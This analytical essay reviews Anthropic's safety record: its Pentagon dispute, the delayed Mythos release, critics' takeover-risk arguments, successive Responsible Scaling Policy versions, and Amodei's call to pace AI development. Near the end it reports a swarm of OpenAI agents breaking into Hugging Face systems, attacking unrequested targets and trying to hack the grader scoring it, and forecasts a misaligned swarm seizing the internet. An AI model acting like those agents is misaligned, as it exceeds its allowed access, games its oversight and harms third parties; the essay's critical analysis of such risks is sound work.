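- publishing long safety reports
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

He defended the changes to the written commitments as necessary flexibility. He took responsibility for the bill, the letter and the comment, and said Anthropic could have handled them better.

His answer on speed was the weakest. He said that the chips, the computing deals and the automated research were ordinary business, and that they predated his call for the industry to slow down. Both may be true, but a frontier company accelerates the field through its ordinary business. Anthropic's sacrifices show that it will give things up for safety, but not that the good it does outweighs the speed it adds. Three of the nine are specific enough to examine.

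#### The Pentagon's terms

By early 2026 the US military was using Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis and planning operations. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term.

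Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei's public statement that day, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), gave a different reason for each exclusion. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up with this. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He wrote that they might be critical to national defence but current models were too unreliable to run them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them.

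The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days. Amodei had known this might happen. In his statement, he mentioned the threat and said the government had never before used the label on an American company.

The contract at stake was worth $200 million, according to Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a Chinese account of the company. That was about 2% of the $9 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at the end of 2025. Anthropic says the label cost it far more, billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It was suing the government at the time, which gave it a reason to put the figure high. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic also warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes could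 reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

The courts have disagreed about the government's motives. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the label, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a version based on a different law, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to punish its advocacy. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse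 (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

Anthropic could have signed, and every threat pushed it towards doing so. Its refusal is the best evidence that the company will accept a serious loss over a principle. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, but the Pentagon said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in one. News reports that Anthropic gave the court also said the company had raised concerns about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

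The dispute was also about what customers may do with Claude. It says little about whether Anthropic would hold back its own research.

#### The delayed release of Mythos

Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then it shared them only with a few partners, who used them to defend against cyberattacks. Amodei told Calvin that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He gave no figure for lost sales.

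Amodei presents the delay as Anthropic's own decision, but it was less clearly voluntary than the refusal in February. A company that released a powerful hacking tool without good filters could expect lawsuits and angry governments, so caution was partly self-protection. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did lose a lot through the items on Amodei's list, but that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some of which the public couldn't see, forced the decision.

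Delaying a release also hurts a company's sales more than its research, because its own staff can keep using the model to build the next one. And the delay may gain little time. By October, Constantin noted, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

#### Customers linked to China

In the February statement Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the Pentagon contract was worth. He describes the decision as voluntary and against the company's short-term interest. Other American companies could have picked up some of these customers. But the figure is his own, and he offered it while trying to persuade the Pentagon of Anthropic's patriotism. The policy also keeps a strong model away from possible competitors.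 It follows from his premise about authoritarian states, so anyone who rejects that premise will be less impressed by it as a sacrifice for safety.

The record therefore supports the claim about revenue fairly well. The claim about giving up a lead depends mostly on the Mythos delay and Amodei's estimate of what Anthropic lost by it.

### Critics who think the danger is greater

Some of Anthropic's sharpest critics share its fear of catastrophe and think it should do much more about it. Their arguments challenge different premises.

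#### Mowshowitz on where the top is

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it encourages its rivals to join both races. He overstates when he says Amodei admits this. Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field but denies that his strategy means rushing. Mowshowitz's objection doesn't depend on that admission, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If he is right, rivals who copied them perfectly would still be unsafe, and speeding up the field would have achieved very little. He adds that Anthropic could exert much of the same influence from second place.

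Mowshowitz's underlying disagreement with Amodei is about what kind of problem alignment is. He thinks Anthropic looks great to anyone who believes a careful, competent operation will be enough, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. In Anthropic's own terms, he fears that the pessimistic scenario is true while the company's strategy suits the intermediate one.

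Amodei has answered part of this. He replied directly to the point about second place by claiming that influence is much stronger at the frontier, though he supports this only with his own experience. He addressed whether Anthropic's standards are high enough in November, when he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

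#### Greenblatt on high estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to how Amodei's January essay treated people who expect an AI takeover. Amodei warned against "doomerism", which he described partly as thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way. Greenblatt agreed that some people are sensationalist, but argued that Amodei conflated them with people who reach a very high estimate of the risk by careful reasoning. He noted that some of Anthropic's own alignment researchers think the risk is much higher than Amodei implies, and wished Amodei had engaged with their arguments.

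Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. This includes takeovers that many people might survive, so it isn't an estimate of extinction and can't be compared directly with Amodei's 25%. His main reason is that recursive self-improvement may quickly produce systems far beyond human ability. He doesn't think today's methods would control such systems, and he considers the behaviour of current models weak evidence about them. Even if Anthropic had a three-month lead and spent that time on safety, he would put the risk at perhaps 20%. On that view, the world could still be in great danger even if every company became as careful as Anthropic.

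He also disputes the claim that a halt is infeasible. He thinks the United States and China could verify and enforce some agreements to slow down, such as one to destroy a large share of their computing power, though he doubts they have the political will. And he thinks companies protect their models so poorly that a capable state could steal them, which would make staying ahead less useful.

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, sided with Greenblatt and accused Amodei of attacking a straw man. Amodei had said that pessimists assume an AI with one narrow goal. Mowshowitz quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who replied that the number of goals makes no difference. Power is as useful to a system that wants a hundred things as to one that wants paperclips. This is a good answer to the point about narrow goals, but it doesn't settle whether trained models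 will pursue any goals relentlessly, which Amodei also doubted.

Amodei does not seem to have replied to Greenblatt publicly, but his January essay contains a partial defence. In it, he accepts a milder argument for existential danger and says that laws will be needed, so he was not claiming that Anthropic's care would be enough. By November he was also much more worried about recursive self-improvement, which is central to Greenblatt's argument.

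#### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, addressed an open letter to researchers at the companies on 8 October, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026). He asked them to consider whether their work was pushing humanity towards the brink. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just given speeches at the United Nations that Bengio found very similar to his own, but he thought they were not acting like people who believed they had a choice.

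Bengio rejects two common reasons for continuing: that China must not get there first, and that each company must beat the others because only it will behave morally. He answers that no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. This is a strong reply to a company that wants to win a race, since winning does not help if the winner also loses control. It is weaker against Amodei's claim about influence, which depends only on making a dangerous race somewhat safer. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had said that it and OpenAI cared more about beating competitors than about safety.

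Bengio concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. He says he isn't judging those who stay. He also has a stake in their decision, because the letter invites people to join efforts to build AI that is safe by design, and he founded one of them, the non-profit LawZero. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

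Whether leaving would help depends on who replaces the researchers who leave. A company that replaces worried researchers with less worried ones may build more dangerous models, and may not slow down at all. But if the company can't replace them, or fears that it can't, they gain power over it by threatening to leave. Amodei's own account of recruiting suggests that this power is considerable. He says companies change their practices when they hear why candidates turned them down, and this presumably applies to Anthropic too. Anthropic does not appear to have answered Bengio's letter in public.

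## What has Anthropic promised, and which promises has it changed?

Anthropic's case for building AI assumes that it will hold back when a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. It promised this in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and withdrew the central part of the promise in February 2026. The RSP is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company has issued nine versions.

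### How the policy worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then rules. If a model had a specified dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have specified protections in place before going further. The policy grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In 2023 Anthropic put its models at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that were starting to be able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

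The procedure was most fully worked out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 until the 2026 rewrite:

1. Anthropic named a capability threshold in advance. One threshold, CBRN-3, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use one.
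2. Staff ran full tests when a model was notably stronger than the last one they had fully tested, or after six months of smaller improvements. They tested versions without safety training, because a thief or a skilled user might remove it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the model was safely below the threshold. They had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead, but neither had a formal veto.
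4. If the model was not safely below, Anthropic had to meet a deployment standard, against misuse, and a security standard, against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If the required protections were not ready, the company could use temporary ones that were equally strong, such as blocking answers on a topic. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or delete the weights. It also had to pause training on any model of similar or greater ability until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need these last measures.

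The weakness in this design is that Amodei, who runs the business, was one of the two people deciding whether a rule applied to its next product.

### The promise of 2023 and its first changes

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it ruled out using the danger of competitors' models as a reason to lower the safety level, since that would start a "race to the bottom". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments.

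Anthropic publicized the pledge in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which described the RSP as a policy the company was adopting unilaterally and called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect". The document also welcomed the British government's interest in such policies.

Version 1.0 also had a numerical safety margin, based on effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning at D/6, and ran them each time effective compute grew fourfold. A model just below D/6 at one test would be at about 4 × D/6, or two-thirds of D, at the next. Anthropic should therefore have detected the danger before the model reached D, provided the tests gave a warning as early as intended.

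A year later Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. That seems fair for the delay, but it is harder to be sure about the weak tests, since they could have missed something.

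The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), relaxed the rules that Anthropic had struggled to meet. It raised the longest gap between rounds of tests from three months to six. It also dropped the fixed margin, because Anthropic said nobody could yet measure such margins with confidence, and downgraded the threshold for self-copying to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. But it added a threshold for AI that can do AI research.

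The most important change was in another footnote. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that this made every commitment conditional in principle. Some outsiders had noticed this before the rewrite. A contribution to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that Anthropic had presented the RSP misleadingly, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the company was unlikely to make one.

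Anthropic made two smaller changes in spring 2025, just before it first used ASL-3. In March it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It set the next thresholds but left the protections they would require for "a future update". On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that hold model weights. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. Anthropic argued that someone building a weapon would be more likely to get around the public model's safeguards than to get an employee to steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it first applied.

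### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The trigger was CBRN-3, the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training.

Anthropic applied its rule about doubt and turned on the protections for Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. Its models were passing most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. Kaplan said at the time that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use Opus 4 to make something like COVID. But passing tests does not show that a novice could succeed in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

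On the deployment side, Anthropic had planned four layers:

- access controls, with looser settings only for vetted users
- classifiers that check questions and answers as they happen
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model
- a procedure for finding and fixing new jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions

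The security standard aimed to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders from stealing the model weights. Anthropic expected 5–10% of its employees to work on this. The standard did not cover attacks by states that targeted Anthropic specifically, or by the roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

This is the best example of the RSP working as intended. Anthropic says the prospect of ASL-3 led it to build better classifiers, and that some other companies then built similar ones. The protections were ready in time, so Anthropic did not have to decide whether to pause. They were also affordable, so the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if compliance were expensive. Meeting a standard at launch also did not guarantee that Anthropic would keep meeting it, as the eleven months of contractor chats without biological filters later showed.

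### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarised a report in TIME.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known types of chemical and biological weapon, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. For AI that can automate research, its plans include better logging of its own AI development, tests of its models' character, and experimental security projects. Its recommendation for the industry at that same threshold is much more demanding. It says a developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not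 use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will promote this standard but does not promise to meet it alone.

Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations. In the first, it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model (one past the automated-research threshold), and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made that argument, and Anthropic must match them. Both promises depend on knowing a good deal about rivals' unreleased models. With several companies close together at the frontier, neither situation is likely to come up often.

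In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to publish regular risk reports and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as non-binding and grades itself against. One goal from February was to build an in-house method for breaking its biological filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with reward programmes it had run between April and September, and met the goal in October, almost three months early. This result is specific and useful, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

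The rewrite also gave the trust a formal say that it didn't have before. Both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic defends a risky decision mainly by pointing out that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Otherwise Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide.

The table compares the main changes, including some from before and after the rewrite. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, in effect since 8 July.

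| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding back | 2024: a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | February 2026: of the industry-wide standards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Dangerous models elsewhere | 2023: this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose such a risk | 2024: "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
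| Preparing for the next level | 2023: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | March 2025: "We have decided not to maintain" the commitment |
| Longest gap between tests | 2023: "every 3 months" | 2024: "six months" |
| Insiders outside the ASL-3 security standard | March 2025: "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | May 2025: "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
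| AI that automates research | 2025: can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | July 2026: can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Higher biology threshold | 2025: "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme | May 2026: "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
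| Protection against theft by states | 2025: "At minimum, the ASL-4 Security Standard" for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress | 2026: "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", as a recommendation to the industry |
| Size of a catastrophe | 2023: for example, "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" | 2026: "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
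| Employees who see complete risk reports | February 2026: "all regular-clearance Anthropic staff" | July 2026: "at least 200" |

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for changing its promise was the familiar argument that others will build AI anyway. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. "It wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," Kaplan told TIME, in remarks that Futurism reprinted.

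Anthropic also admitted that part of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors that the danger was real. Often, though, it could not tell whether a model had crossed one. It could assume that the model had and take precautions, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for making others act. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules.

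Its third reason was that nobody could meet the higher requirements alone. As evidence it cited RAND, a research institute that grades security from SL1 to SL5 and considers SL5 "currently not possible". That doesn't show that the next step in the old policy was out of reach. SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, whereas Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one step down. SL5 could have mattered eventually, because Anthropic had said it might need more than ASL-4 for the most advanced AI research threshold.

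Another reason, which Williams and Freund describe, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to conclude that it had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could cost the company a fortune. I find the logic of this reason the most persuasive of the four, though it is hard to check from outside.

 That motive is weaker under the new policy, mainly because crossing a threshold now costs less.

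### What reviewers and critics said

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts public anger and perhaps regulators, and they doubted that a published report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They also feared that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, would copy the weaker commitments without the new openness.

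They still thought the rewrite, which admitted that Anthropic would not pause alone, was better than the two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in its own view would have meant losing its place at the frontier. Or it could have kept the promise and used the footnote about rivals, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little danger. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in use. But they wanted more in return, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals and a harder push for regulation, given that Anthropic now says collective action is the core of the problem.

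They observe that Anthropic's old policy started from strong protections and let the company lower them if rivals were careless, while the new one starts from weaker protections and raises them if rivals do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead. This difference deserves more attention than they give it, because it may lead to very different levels of protection even when companies are equally willing to cooperate. If two companies follow the old policy and each is willing to match the other, both begin with strong protections and neither has a reason to drop them. Under the new policy, both begin with weak protections, and each can wait for evidence that the other has strengthened its own.

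Mowshowitz was much angrier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he summarised the change as Anthropic no longer promising to hold back unsafe models "if someone else did it first", and asked why any other company should now make the commitment. In a companion post, he argued that the new policy has no hard commitments, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what a good argument is. That is an overstatement, since Anthropic has bound itself to publish risk reports on a schedule, to keep its ASL-3 protections, and to delay in the two situations above. He is right, though, that Anthropic judges its own arguments, because outside reviewers can criticise its case for going ahead but cannot reject it.

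Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that getting companies to pause voluntarily had not been a core goal of such policies. He had hoped they would become a floor for regulation if politicians took the risks seriously, and the best available substitute if they did not. Williams and Freund note that he called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" the biggest change in the new version.

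In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers argued over the word "implied". One pointed to an earlier explanation of if-then commitments, which included a promise to delay AI "if needed" until the protections were ready, and thought it would be odd to read into it an unstated exception for when nobody else was delaying. Others replied that the same explanation discussed escape clauses and relied on government action. Anthropic's own 2023 record is clearer than this exchange suggests. The company had called the policy unilateral and the pause a commitment, and in a footnote it had rejected using rivals as an excuse. "Implied" fits the 2024 version, which has an escape clause, but is too weak for the 2023 version.

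### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has revised the RSP four times since February. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and it let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing when it has removed material from a public report. It also reduced the number of employees who must see the full version, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some details.

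The threshold for automated AI research has caused the most trouble. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but warned that this ability was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold and kept only the more distant threshold of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

The threshold Anthropic removed would not have forced a pause, though the timing looks bad. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already begun writing sabotage reports that included much of what that case would have covered. In practice, Anthropic gave up its duty to show that the risk was acceptable and made it a recommendation to the industry.

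The remaining threshold is demanding. If a normal year of progress multiplies effective compute by g, then doubling the pace means a gain of

g × g = g²

in one year. In the current policy Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so that a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold one. The 2025 version had estimated a normal year at 35-fold and put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold.

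In the July revision, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors, such as a chip shortage, slow it down by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway recursive self-improvement, and steady progress is not that. This makes sense as a definition, but it also means that Claude could take over a large share of Anthropic's research without triggering the policy's strictest provisions, as long as overall progress did not accelerate.

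Anthropic has changed the standard of proof here too. In 2025 it had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it could not show that it had not. The research threshold now counts as met "if we determine" that it is.

### Mythos and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos had little to do with these thresholds, because the current RSP does not cover hacking.

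In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required experts to test ASL-3 models for misuse, including in cybersecurity, before release. By 2025, Anthropic had moved cyber operations to a list of abilities under continuing assessment, for which it suggested giving users different levels of access or releasing models in phases. The February 2026 rewrite left out cyber operations, even though Anthropic had its Mythos model that month. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the omission and guessed that Anthropic no longer considered such attacks likely to be catastrophic.

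Anthropic's handling of Mythos closely resembled the phased release it had described in 2025, though no binding threshold required this. That reflects well on the company's conduct but makes the RSP a less reliable guide to what it will do. Another outside reference point appears in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), a timeline of the company's first half-year that ends with a shutdown by the White House in June.

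Anthropic still offers its strongest public model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model and is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for access. When Anthropic released them in November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds.

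The lower threshold succeeds CBRN-3 and covers known types of weapon. Anthropic was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached it. The higher threshold covers new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The policy describes a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading programmes. Today such a team would also need one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. A model crosses the higher threshold if the team could use it in place of the specialist, from designing the agent to spreading it.

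Anthropic had adopted this definition in May, six months before the decision. The change probably made the threshold harder to reach in one way, since a model must now replace an expert rather than just give a team substantial help. It made the threshold easier to reach in another way, because the February risk report had been concerned with something far deadlier than COVID-19.

Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. That is a serious limitation for a threshold meant to give warning. Finding that a model is below the threshold also gives little indication of how far below it is, or how soon its successor might cross it.

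Whether a model crosses the higher threshold matters less now than it would have in 2025. Under the old policy, Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet defined. Under the current one, Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them. The policy includes security strong enough to resist well-resourced thieves only as a recommendation to the industry.

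### Correction or retreat?

Anthropic says it always expected to change the RSP as it learned more, and much of the record supports this. In 2023 nobody had run a policy like it. Some of the early tests were placeholders, nobody could measure the fixed safety margins, and biological risk proved too ambiguous for a simple threshold. Anthropic published its lapses and kept a log of its changes. It also built the ASL-3 protections, the first substantial thing the policy required. Some later changes, especially the risk reports and the trust's new powers, made the company more accountable.

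The less flattering interpretation rests largely on timing. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval after missing it, abandoned the promise to prepare for the next level shortly before it would have applied, and removed the nearer research threshold when it could barely rule out having reached it. It said openly that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Each change has a sensible explanation. But if Anthropic were only learning from experience, we would expect it to find some rules too loose, and most of the commitments it changed became easier to keep.

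New knowledge explains the changes to tests and thresholds well, but it is a poor explanation for the change to the promise to hold back. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that competitors might be less careful and that this would tempt it to lower its standards, because it wrote a footnote forbidding that. It later learned that governments were slower to act than it had hoped and that the highest protections were harder to build. Those are reasons to regret the promise, and possibly good reasons to withdraw it, but the promise was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold in those conditions.

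Anthropic can still choose to stop, and sometimes does. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The RSP did not require the pause, which Amodei announced in an essay.

The versions differ most on what Anthropic may do if a model is over a threshold, its protections are not ready, and a careless rival is about to release something similar. Anthropic says this has not yet happened. In 2023 it promised to stop, except in an extreme emergency. From 2024 it could lower its protections if it admitted the danger and lobbied the government. Now it can go ahead if the board and the trust approve its reasons and it publishes them.

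## When did Anthropic start calling for a slowdown, and what has it done?

Amodei first called on the whole AI industry to slow down in September 2026. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had already asked developers to pause work on their most powerful systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time.

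He was thinking mainly of what researchers could learn. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on alignment.

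This is a decent argument about alignment experiments, but a pause in 2023 could have had other uses. Even without a more capable model to study, companies could have secured their models against theft, and governments could have written laws or started talks with China. Amodei counts more time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down now, and it would have been a benefit in 2023 too.

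Some of his colleagues took a public position before he did. In July 2026, Anthropic co-founders were among more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies who signed an open letter on pacing AI development. Other signatories worked at OpenAI, Google, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines. The letter did not bind the companies, but it made it harder for them to dismiss the idea as something only outsiders wanted.

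### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, four days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was recursive self-improvement. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Left unchecked, he said, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, so companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

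The other was an incident earlier that summer, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring its work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

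The incident is good evidence that agents can already cooperate on harmful actions nobody requested. The botnet is a forecast that depends on how fast capabilities grow. Amodei also had an obvious commercial interest in drawing attention to a rival's worst failure. He partly addressed that concern by acknowledging that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents and saying every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

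### The three steps, and what pacing excludes

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
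2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

The evaluators come first because the other two steps depend on them. A company has little reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

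Under pacing, companies would keep training more capable models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast". In November he repeated that he opposed a pause.

### How OpenAI and the White House responded

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably within days. A company gives up little by approving a proposal that has no numbers in it. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind was advertising the self-improvement that Amodei wanted to limit. On 29 November it credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

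The White House took up parts of the first and third steps. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge is looser than a promise to give outsiders the same access as an employee. The administration also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in his second essay.

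### How far embedded evaluation has got

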